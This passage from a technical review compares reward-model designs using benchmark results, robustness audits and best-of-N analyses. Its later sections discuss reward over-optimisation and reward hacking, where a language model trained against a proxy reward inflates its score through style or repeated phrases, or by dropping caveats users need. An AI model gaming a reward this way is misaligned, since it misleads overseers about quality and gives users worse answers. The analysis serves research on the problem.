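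Three judges and nine test sets give 27 accuracy comparisons for each decision model. Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. In eight more, the data were precise enough to show that the difference was under five points, and the remaining 11 were inconclusive. Three of Jev's four wins were on yes-or-no criteria, and all its losses were on graded ones. The Decider was significantly better in eight comparisons, mostly on graded criteria, and significantly worse in five.

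A decision model can often replace a cheap language-model judge, but sometimes this reflects the judge's weakness more than the decision model's strength. On the assistant replies, always giving the same rating without reading the reply would be right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models. Only the Decider did better, at 63.1%. On the essays, the Decider scored 47.1%, close to the 51.4% that human raters scored against one another, while Jev and two of the language models scored 15% or less.

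The two kinds of judge often make the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong but very confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

On every graded test set, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For the essays, the average agreement between Jev and the language models was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their agreement with the labels was 0.18. One possible reason is that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria didn't spell out. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did, which would happen if they interpreted the criteria more strictly.

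Shared errors limit what a developer can gain from a cascade, in which a cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to an expensive one. Passing a case on improves the result only if the expensive judge is right where the cheap one was wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such cascades and used the correct labels to choose the confidence threshold, which a real developer couldn't do. Even then, cascades starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, and those starting with the Decider by at most 1.7. Using each vendor's more expensive model as the second judge didn't help more, and neither did asking the language models to reason harder.

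Written reasoning helped the Fast-Slow model much more, adding almost seven points over its first-token verdicts. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Wu and colleagues' benchmarks include many maths and coding questions, where a judge can work out which response is correct. But a judge can't deduce how strictly a particular group of teachers marks essays, so the extra tokens may improve ratings of that kind very little.

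## How well each design agrees with human preferences

Published accuracy scores for reward models rarely show which design agrees best with people. ArmoRM uses a Llama-3 backbone from 2024, while newer competitors have stronger backbones and often far more training data, so a difference in accuracy could come from the backbone, the data or the design. The Structural Reward Model's public results have a similar problem, because the versions with notes had extra training. The most informative experiments keep the backbone and the training responses fixed and change only the labels or the form of the verdict.

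### Ratings, preferences and justifications for the same responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA (a different group from the one behind ArmoRM) collected several kinds of label for the same pairs of responses, so that they could train the same backbone, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on each kind. Annotators rated each response on the five HelpSteer attributes, which include helpfulness and verbosity. They also chose the better response, marked how much better it was, and wrote a short justification.

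| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
| Preferences, with the verdict as generated text | 90.0 |
| Written justifications followed by the verdict | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7. These figures follow the paper's table, but its text reverses them. The two kinds of label worked about equally well, since the 0.3-point gap is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point for the benchmark's 2,985 pairs.

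It mattered more whether training used all the information in the labels. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label. The version that scored 92.7 multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 to 3:

loss = −m · log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

At the same score gap, a pair labelled "much better" changes the parameters three times as much as one labelled "slightly better". This weighting raised the score by 1.2 points over the ordinary loss.

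Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of label by taking the model trained on helpfulness ratings and training it further on the weighted preferences, which brought its score to 93.7. The labels seem to contain different information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. But the gain over helpfulness ratings alone is only 0.7 points, which isn't strong evidence by itself.

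### Whether more dimensions improve agreement

Scoring all five attributes gave a result 0.6 points lower than scoring helpfulness alone. The difference could be chance, but the four additional ratings per response didn't improve accuracy. This may be because the helpfulness rating is already close to an overall judgment, while more complexity or verbosity can be good or bad depending on the prompt. In VL-MDR's ablation, dimension labels helped by about two points, but they covered only the dimensions that the judges considered essential for each question.

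ArmoRM seems to be stronger evidence for named dimensions. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, 5.4 points more than the scalar model that supplied its backbone. Wang and colleagues also report results for each section, which show where the gain came from.

| RewardBench section | Scalar model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
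| Older preference sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |

The two largest gains are in reasoning and hard chat. A pairwise model based on Llama-3 8B, which reads both responses together and has no named dimensions, scored 94.7 for reasoning and 85.7 overall, so most of the gain in reasoning doesn't require named dimensions. ArmoRM's additional training data could also have contributed to that gain, since it included 80,000 pairs from a dataset of marked maths solutions.

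ArmoRM did no better than the scalar model on the older preference sets. People often disagree about the pairs in these sets, but a design that agreed better with human preferences in general should still have scored at least slightly higher on them.

### What written reasoning adds

In the HelpSteer2 experiment, learning to write justifications made the verdicts less accurate. The model that generated only a verdict scored 90.0, and the one that first wrote a justification scored 88.1. The second model learned by imitating a small set of short, free-form comments from annotators, and Wang and colleagues warn that larger or more structured data could give a different result.

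A year later, much of the same NVIDIA team got the opposite result with a different training method. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. They trained scalar and generative reward models on the same human preferences, but used reinforcement learning for the generative models instead of having them imitate justifications. Across four choices of training data, the generative models scored 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than the scalar models on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, they scored between 0.3 points lower and 6.2 points higher.

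However, the scalar models used a different backbone, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team also tried it for the generative models, without success, and switched to a 49B Nemotron model that had already been trained to reason at length. Some of the generative models' advantage may therefore come from that earlier training.

The Fast-Slow reward model of Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because one Qwen3-8B model gives both the immediate verdicts and the verdicts after reasoning. Reasoning raised its average accuracy from 77.6% to 84.2%. Extra reinforcement learning for its reasoning changed the accuracy of its immediate verdicts by at most 0.7 points, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

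Reasoning helps in nearly the same subjects in both experiments. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench by subject, with the HelpSteer3 models trained on the full dataset.

| Subject | HelpSteer3, scalar | HelpSteer3, generative | Qwen3-8B, first token | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Safety | 91.4 | 90.6 | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Maths | 82.7 | 91.4 | 75.7 | 89.4 |
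| Code | 66.1 | 75.0 | 64.9 | 75.8 |

In both experiments, reasoning raised accuracy by about 9 to 14 points in maths and code, and by less than 1.5 points, if at all, in chat and safety. Most chat pairs on RM-Bench test factual knowledge, and a judge usually can't deduce a fact it never learned. If it never learned the limit for power banks, it can compare the two answers at length and still miss the error.

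The same pattern holds on JudgeBench, where reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 58.6% to 77.6% on logic questions but lowered it slightly, from 62.6% to 61.9%, on knowledge questions. The main exception is ordinary chat on RewardBench, where reasoning added 6.3 points.

### Scalar and generative models from different families

Wu and colleagues also compared reward models from many developers on the same three benchmarks. Most of these models differ in backbone, data and design at once.

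| Reward model | Design | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 19 dimensions | 90.4 | 69.3 | 59.7 | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 93.1 | 72.1 | 62.9 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Generative | 88.5 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 79.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
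| Fast-Slow, 8B | Reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

(ArmoRM scores 90.4 here because this average leaves out the older preference sets.)

The Fast-Slow model has the highest average, 1.1 points above the best scalar model. This lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, where the Fast-Slow model is 5.3 points ahead. The two are nearly equal on JudgeBench, and the scalar model is 1.7 points ahead on RewardBench. The average lead is also small compared with the inconsistencies in published scores. For example, ArmoRM scores 69.3 on RM-Bench in one of the paper's tables and 67.7 in another.

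Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Fast-Slow model both have Qwen3-8B as their backbone. According to Wu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from 20 million annotations, while they trained the Fast-Slow model on 20,000 pairs. With so little data, the Fast-Slow model's immediate verdicts averaged 77.6%, compared with 83.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2. A very large set of labels therefore seems able to make up for most of what reasoning adds. This suits a developer who can pay for the labels once and needs to judge millions of responses cheaply.

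The two Skywork models are both scalar, but the newer one, which has a different backbone and different data, averages 7.2 points more. That improvement is larger than the 6.6 points that reasoning added to the Fast-Slow model and the 5.4 points between ArmoRM and its scalar backbone. ArmoRM's low position in this table is therefore weak evidence against named dimensions, and nobody seems to have trained a multi-head reward model on Qwen3-8B with 20 million annotations.

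### Easy and hard pairs

Wu and colleagues justify their design with the claim that generative reward models do better on RM-Bench's hard pairs, while scalar ones do better on its easy pairs. But these labels depend only on which answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that always scored the more elaborate answer higher would get all of the easy pairs right and none of the hard ones. A high score on easy pairs may therefore partly reflect a bias toward elaborate answers.

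| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B, scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 |
| HelpSteer3 scalar, code data only | 94.0 | 82.1 | 52.2 |
| HelpSteer3 scalar, multilingual data only | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| BR-RM, 14B, generative | 92.0 | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, first token | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 |

The claim fits many of the older models, but these results don't support it as a general rule. BR-RM matches the scalar INF-ORM on easy pairs and is far ahead on hard ones. But reasoning improves the Qwen3-8B model most on easy pairs (10.1 points) and least on hard ones (5.9 points), the opposite of the claimed pattern. The breakdown by difficulty also omits Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest scalar model in the comparison.

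Training data can greatly affect accuracy on hard pairs. The two HelpSteer3 models in the table have the same design and backbone, but their accuracy on hard pairs differs by 27.8 points. The scalar model trained on multilingual data outperforms the generative model trained on the same data, which scores 75.1 on hard pairs.

The annotators' instructions are a likely explanation. Wang and colleagues asked those comparing code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. These are reasonable criteria for judging software, but only correctness counts on RM-Bench, so a reward model that had learned the annotators' preferences faithfully would lose accuracy when the faulty program was better presented.

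### A test in product search

*SHE* (Jiao, Jin and colleagues, 2025; not the BR-RM group) compared scalar and generative reward models by what they contributed to training a language model at the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The language model judges how well a product matches a search query. It interprets the query and the product, compares their categories and attributes, and then gives a grade. A reward model can assess the steps that have no answer key, such as interpreting the query.

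The team measured the result with macro F1, which averages F1 across grades so that rare grades count as much as common ones. On about 13,000 samples from the live site, training with GRPO alone gave 77.04. Adding a scalar reward model raised this to 77.31, and adding a generative one raised it to 77.66.

The generative model ranks highest, but the differences are tiny. If about 79% of the grades were correct, as on the team's main test set, the sampling error for accuracy would be around 0.35 points, the same as the gap between the two reward models. Jiao and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't say whether the two reward models were the same size or used the same training data. The baseline was already rewarded for correct final grades, so the experiment measures only what a reward model adds to that reward.

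When the finished system was deployed, human assessors preferred its search results to the old ones for all four types of query tested, but orders and sales value fell slightly at first. The team found that an earlier stage of the search engine was supplying products that were relevant but sold poorly. The assessors had judged relevance, which was only part of what the company wanted.

### Whose preferences the labels record

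Pairwise accuracy measures agreement with the labels, and many labels don't record a person's preference. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model can detect mistakes, so a model could do well on both and still poorly predict which of two correct answers people would prefer.

Wang and colleagues' best model trailed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, by 5.7 points on RewardBench's hard chat category. When they looked into why, they found that GPT-4 had supplied the labels for three of the category's subsets. The gap was between 10.8 and 19.2 points on those three, and between 0.8 and 2.2 points on the three with human labels. The Skywork model's training data included judgments by GPT-4, so the model had probably learned GPT-4's preferences in addition to people's.

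ArmoRM's gain of 11.7 points on hard chat may have a similar source. About a third of the pairs used to train its gate came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated. This would be easy to check, but nobody has published ArmoRM's gain separately for the human and GPT-4 labels.

RewardBench's maths section has another flaw. The correct solutions often put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that scores boxed answers higher could therefore rank these pairs correctly without checking the maths. Wang and colleagues no longer consider RewardBench useful for comparing top reward models, both because of this flaw and because the best models already score above 95%.

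Human annotators can disagree about which response is better. In the HelpSteer2 project, agreement between them was only 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To get cleaner labels, the researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart. They then excluded 22% of the remaining pairs because their average preference was close to zero. After this filtering, agreement rose to 0.878.

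Removing comparisons on which annotators disagree is sensible for training, since a label that reverses when other people are asked is mostly noise. But accuracy on the filtered data covers only cases where people agree, so it doesn't show how a reward model handles choices that divide them, such as between a short answer and a thorough one when both are correct. Annotators can also agree and be wrong. For example, if the friendlier of two answers misstates the limit for power banks and no annotator checks it, they may all prefer that answer.

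Pairwise accuracy also weights every pair equally, whether the mistake is trivial or serious, and counts a right verdict in full even when the stated reason is wrong. This helps explain why the more accurate of two reward models can be the worse one to train with. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three scalar reward models and tested the resulting models on Arena Hard, where the original had scored 62.4 before this training.

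| Reward model used for training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English data | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The multilingual reward model had the highest accuracy on RM-Bench but produced the weakest language model. Accuracy on JudgeBench predicted which reward model would produce the best language model, but not the order of the other two. The comparison isn't quite fair to the multilingual reward model, because each language model was trained on prompts from its reward model's training data. Multilingual prompts may be worse preparation for the test used to compare the language models.

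### Choosing the best of several answers

Correlation is another common measure of agreement, particularly for judges that give each response a score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can choose poorly between responses even when its scores correlate fairly well with reference scores. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

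The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The difference arises because most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference). Suppose a judge scores every answer to a simple question about power banks near 90 and every answer to an obscure question about customs law near 40. If the reference scores differ in the same way, the overall correlation will be high even if the judge can't tell which power-bank answer contains the false limit.

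Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of responses to one prompt. To measure how much a judge helps, Landesberg compares its choices with random choice and with perfect choice:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

If four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score has to choose at random, so its average recovery is zero. A judge that picks the second-best response has a recovery of −27%, because 0.70 is below the random average. In the study, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing.

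Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt ended in a tie. On 7,000 pairs, having GPT-5 compare the two responses directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

Those recovery figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. The pairs that GPT-5 had scored as ties, although their reference scores differed, provide better evidence. When GPT-5 compared the two responses in each of these pairs directly, it agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell many of them apart even though its separate scores didn't show a difference. The advantage of comparing responses directly was less consistent in stricter tests with four responses.

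A scalar or multi-head reward model returns a continuous number, so it rarely produces exact ties, though it can still rank responses wrongly. Ties are more of a problem for generative reward models that write a score for each response on a coarse scale. To reduce ties in best-of-N selection, a developer could have the model compare responses directly, average several sampled scores, or compute an expected score from the token probabilities.

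Landesberg takes the reference scores as given and doesn't show that they reflect people's votes, so the 21.0% figure may not apply to human judgments. The distinction between the two correlations holds whatever the scores represent.

Pairwise accuracy avoids differences between prompts because both responses in a pair answer the same one. But it depends heavily on how far apart the responses' reference scores are. In the direct comparisons, GPT-5's accuracy was 66.3% when the scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. With those same accuracies, it would score about 80% on a benchmark with equal numbers of close and far-apart pairs, and about 91% on one where nine in ten pairs were far apart.

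This also helps to reconcile the study with Malik and colleagues' finding that RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results. A benchmark can rank reward models correctly without showing how much any of them will improve a particular product. Responses sampled from a single language model are often similar in quality, so the developer would have to measure accuracy on that model's own responses, labeled by its users.

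## Robustness to changed inputs and to optimisation

A reward model that ranks benchmark pairs correctly can still fail in use. Users make typing errors and ask about new subjects, and a language model in training may write responses unlike any in the benchmark. "Robustness" can mean three things: the reward model's judgements stay the same when the input changes in ways that don't affect quality, they stay accurate on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, or they stay accurate while a language model trains against them. The last is the most demanding, because training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, whether or not they are good.

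A reward model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, one trained mainly on travel questions might score the correct power-bank answer A above the polished but false answer B, even with typing errors or synonyms, but score answers about medicine doses by their layout. A second might be accurate on both subjects but become unreliable when a web link follows the question. A third might have neither weakness but give a very high score to any answer that repeats "according to the latest airline rules" in every sentence. Hardly anyone writes like that, so this flaw doesn't affect its benchmark accuracy, but a language model trained against this reward model may well learn to repeat the phrase.

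### Ten changes that should not matter

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on pairs from RM-Bench before and after ten kinds of change. The table shows how many models became significantly less confident in the correct answer to chat questions.

| Change | Applied to | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
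| Random username after the question | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link after the question | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Responses | 4 |
| Markdown structure | Responses | 9 |
| Synonyms | Responses | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 |
| Translation into a longer, structured version | Responses | 11 |

Four models had no significant drop at all. The paper's text says that 21 models failed under both kinds of change, to prompts and to responses, but its table shows only 15.

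Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred response. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the confidence after the change from the confidence before it, and then computed

effect size = average difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

If a change lowers confidence by 0.03 on average and the standard deviation is 0.10, the effect size is 0.3. The significance test randomly flipped the signs of the differences many times. If the change had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise, so the real result should look like the results with flipped signs.

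Measuring confidence reveals shifts that don't show up in accuracy, but a drop in confidence doesn't always matter. If a model's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on every pair, all its verdicts stay the same.

Some of the changes aren't clearly neutral either. Many wrong answers in RM-Bench's chat section differ only slightly from the right ones, for example by saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition", so swapping in synonyms could blur the difference the reward model has to detect. Zang and colleagues describe the rewritten responses as semantically equivalent, but later write that synonyms and translation alter the semantic core. In such cases, lower confidence may be justified. A random username is a cleaner test because it can't affect which answer is better.

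### Differences between types of reward model

Most of the 26 models have a scoring head. Three are general chat models used as generative judges, and the remaining two are language models trained with DPO. Their reward for a response depends on how much more probable that training made the response.

| Reward models | Number | Significant drops out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 1 | 2 |
| Others with a scoring head | 20 | 0 to 8, average 4.5 |
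| Generative | 3 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| DPO-trained | 2 | 0 and 5 |

The generative models did slightly better than the average scoring head, but two of them have at least 70 billion parameters, while most of the scoring heads use backbones with 7 or 8 billion. The generative models were also prompted to ignore style, formatting, language and length, which covers most of the changes to the responses. Being able to give such instructions is an advantage of generative models, but using them here makes the comparison less even.

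Qwen3-8B allows a closer comparison because it serves both as a generative judge and as the backbone of a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The judge had five significant drops and the scalar model had two, but the scalar model's drops were larger, at 0.35 for synonyms and 0.44 for translation, compared with 0.11 and 0.14 for the judge. Another scalar model from the same series, with a Llama backbone, had six significant drops. These results don't suggest that either design is reliably more robust.

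The audit also includes FsfairX, the scalar model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone.

| Change | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Web link | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| Typing errors | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Synonyms | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Translation | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Noise in the prompt lowered FsfairX's confidence but not ArmoRM's, while rewriting the responses affected both about equally. The two models share a backbone, so the difference must come from ArmoRM's heads, its gate or the data that trained them. This is some of the better evidence that scoring named objectives helps with robustness, but it concerns a single pair of models. The measure may also affect the two models differently, because the sigmoid compresses the large gaps between FsfairX's scores but barely distorts the very small gaps between ArmoRM's.

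For all types of model, drops were rare in maths and code but common in chat and safety. Some language-model judges have also given credit to answers with no content. Adding such answers to the training data as negative examples has reduced this problem.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether falling confidence matters for training. They chose five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones, and used each to train two language models by PPO, one under normal conditions and one with altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two on 100 prompts. The larger a reward model's effect size, the less often the language model trained under altered conditions won (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy predicted this much less well (−0.26).

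The result supports measuring confidence, but choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get. The training prompts also came from the same RM-Bench chat questions as the audit. Each comparison was between two language models trained with the same reward model, so the experiment doesn't show which reward model produces the best language model.

### When more optimisation makes the answers worse

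Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect of training against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label preference pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both reward models. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. Over-optimisation is this later stage, in which the reward still rises while quality falls.

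They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the language model's responses have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-N selection it is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.0 for N = 405. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score approximately followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

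where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5 and is back at zero when d reaches 5. Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

### SMORM: an overall head trained with attribute heads

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tests whether attribute ratings can make an overall score harder to exploit. Its reward model, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and one for each of several rated attributes, all with the same backbone vector as input. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on the overall head's scores for preference pairs and the squared error of the attribute heads' predicted ratings, which is also the loss used to train ArmoRM's heads. The preference pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. After training, a developer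 can use the overall head's score, the average of the attribute heads' scores, or the average of both.

The paper links the two losses in three steps. The first connects errors in scores to errors in preferences. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so if the errors on the two responses are independent,

average error in preference probability ≤ ¼ · √(2 · mean squared error of the scores)

With a typical score error of 0.4, the predicted preference probabilities are off by at most 0.14 on average. More accurate scores lower this limit.

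The next step is a statistical argument that training the heads together makes the scores more accurate. Attribute ratings add to the information that preference pairs provide about the backbone's parameters, so estimates of those parameters vary less from one training set to another. The proof requires plenty of data and a single backbone that can fit both kinds of label without bias, which real data may not allow. When the rating loss had ten times the weight of the preference loss, the overall head did slightly worse than an ordinary scalar model.

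The last step concerns reward hacking. If the attributes together correlate positively with overall preference, then for every response

average attribute score ≥ c · overall score − ε

with constants c and ε that depend on the data. Suppose c is 0.5. A response with an overall score of 2 must then have an average attribute score of at least 0.8 if ε is 0.2, but the guarantee falls to −2 if ε is 3. The paper doesn't report either constant for a trained model, so it is unclear whether the guarantee means much in practice.

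The inequality also compares two predictions from the same vector. If a strange response produces a vector like that of an excellent answer, both scores will be high and the inequality will hold even though the response is bad. The proof takes the backbone as given, so it would apply equally to heads trained separately on a frozen backbone, and any benefit of joint training would have to be shown by experiment.

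### SMORM on unfamiliar prompts

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, reward models, particularly those with scoring heads, often become less accurate when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes. To test SMORM for this, its developers trained several reward models, all built on Gemma 2B, on preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source and on two benchmarks from other sources. GRM, the strongest competitor, is a scalar model that is also trained to generate text. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

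| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Three scalar models combined | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| SMORM, overall head | 40,000 | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |
| Scalar | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three scalar models combined | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
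| GRM | 400,000 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| SMORM, overall head | 400,000 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 pairs, SMORM beat the scalar model by 9.8 points on HHH-Alignment but by only 2.2 on MT-Bench, where the three combined models did best. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 pairs, so sampling error could account for SMORM's 3.6-point lead over GRM.

The comparison with the scalar model has a different problem, because SMORM was also trained on HelpSteer2, whose human-rated responses the other models never saw. The gain could come from the additional text, the quality of the ratings or the use of several attributes. Training a scalar model on the same HelpSteer2 responses, with the ratings converted into preferences, would have helped to separate these explanations.

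### SMORM under optimisation

The optimisation experiment has a better control. The researchers trained the reward models on 80,000 preference pairs collected by Skywork. For the attribute heads, they used only the HelpSteer2 examples already among these pairs, so SMORM had more labels but no additional responses. They then optimised Gemma 2B on prompts from Unified-Feedback, which came from a different distribution, and scored the results with a 7B gold model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They ran PPO without the usual KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point.

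In the paper's curves for a 2B reward model, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-N selection as N increased. ODIN, a reward model that separates quality from length, showed the reverse. SMORM's gold score rose steadily in both settings, even when only its overall head supplied the reward.

The researchers also trained a scalar model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. In best-of-N selection, the average did worse than the scalar model alone, apparently because the attribute scores were poor. Adding attribute scores to the reward is therefore not enough, and the benefit seems to come from training the heads on a shared backbone.

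With Mistral 7B as the backbone, neither the scalar model nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation on the unfamiliar prompts, but SMORM still reached a higher gold score. A stronger backbone may provide some of the same protection.

In a separate comparison, GPT-4o ranked responses from the model trained with SMORM above those from the model trained with a scalar reward in 75.7% of cases and below them in 23.8%. Against GRM, the figures were 69.5% and 30.1%. The judging prompt listed level of detail among the criteria, so longer answers may have contributed to these wins.

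### Why attribute labels might protect the overall score

If the correct answer is also the longer one in most preference pairs about travel, a scalar model can reach a low loss by scoring length. Correctness ratings make this less likely, because right and wrong long answers get different ratings. The backbone has to represent the false limit in answer B to predict that answer's rating, and the overall head can then use that information.

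But the overall head does not have to do so, because it has its own weights and could still rely mostly on length. Protection therefore depends on whether the information also helps predict preferences, which it usually does if annotators check facts.

The researchers looked for this effect by scoring the trained language models with SMORM's own attribute heads. Training against the scalar model raised the scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against SMORM raised all five. This result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the heads share a backbone with the reward that the second language model learned to maximise. Higher verbosity also isn't necessarily an improvement.

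Joint training more clearly benefits the attribute heads. With Mistral 7B and the smaller datasets, it raised their accuracy from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench and from 52.0% to 64.4% on RM-Bench. One reason seems to be that the style scores became less noisy. When two RM-Bench answers share a style, their complexity scores should hardly differ. In the model trained only on attributes, the difference in complexity had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. After joint training, the variance was 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness.

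### What happens to a quality that is not on the list

None of SMORM's attributes measures whether an answer is candid about uncertainty. A good answer about power banks might add that rules differ between airlines and that the user should check before flying. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), give a general argument about what happens to such qualities. Applied to a list of dimensions, it has three premises:

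1. The list leaves out a quality that users value.
2. The language model can give up some of that quality in exchange for higher scores on the list.
3. Optimisation is strong enough to find and make these exchanges.

Optimisation therefore lowers the omitted quality. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model, the reward depends on only some of the attributes that users value, and limited resources mean that more of one attribute leaves less for the rest. When the reward is highest, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes.

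Suppose an answer about power banks has room for 100 words, divided among giving facts, making the answer easy to follow, and saying what is uncertain. For each purpose, the value to the user is the square root of the number of words, so each additional word adds less. The reward includes only facts and clarity. The starting model is overcautious and uses 60 words on uncertainty.

| Stage | Facts | Clarity | Candour | Reward | Value to the user |
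|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 60 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Early | 35 | 35 | 30 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Late | 45 | 45 | 10 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Highest reward | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation improves the answer at first by removing unnecessary caveats. Later it removes caveats that the user needs, and the answer ends up worse than it was at the start. The reward rises throughout, much as the proxy score did in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. Changing the weights can stop style from making up for a false fact, but it can't fix this problem because candour has no weight to change.

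The first premise is true of almost any fixed list. The second is less certain. If factuality raters mark down an unqualified claim that holds for only some airlines, candour raises the factuality score, so optimisation may preserve candour. This can't happen in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because every attribute there uses up resources and none supports another. Whether the third premise holds depends on how the reward model is used. Choosing the best of 16 answers can't remove caveats that all 16 contain, but a long run of reinforcement learning could.

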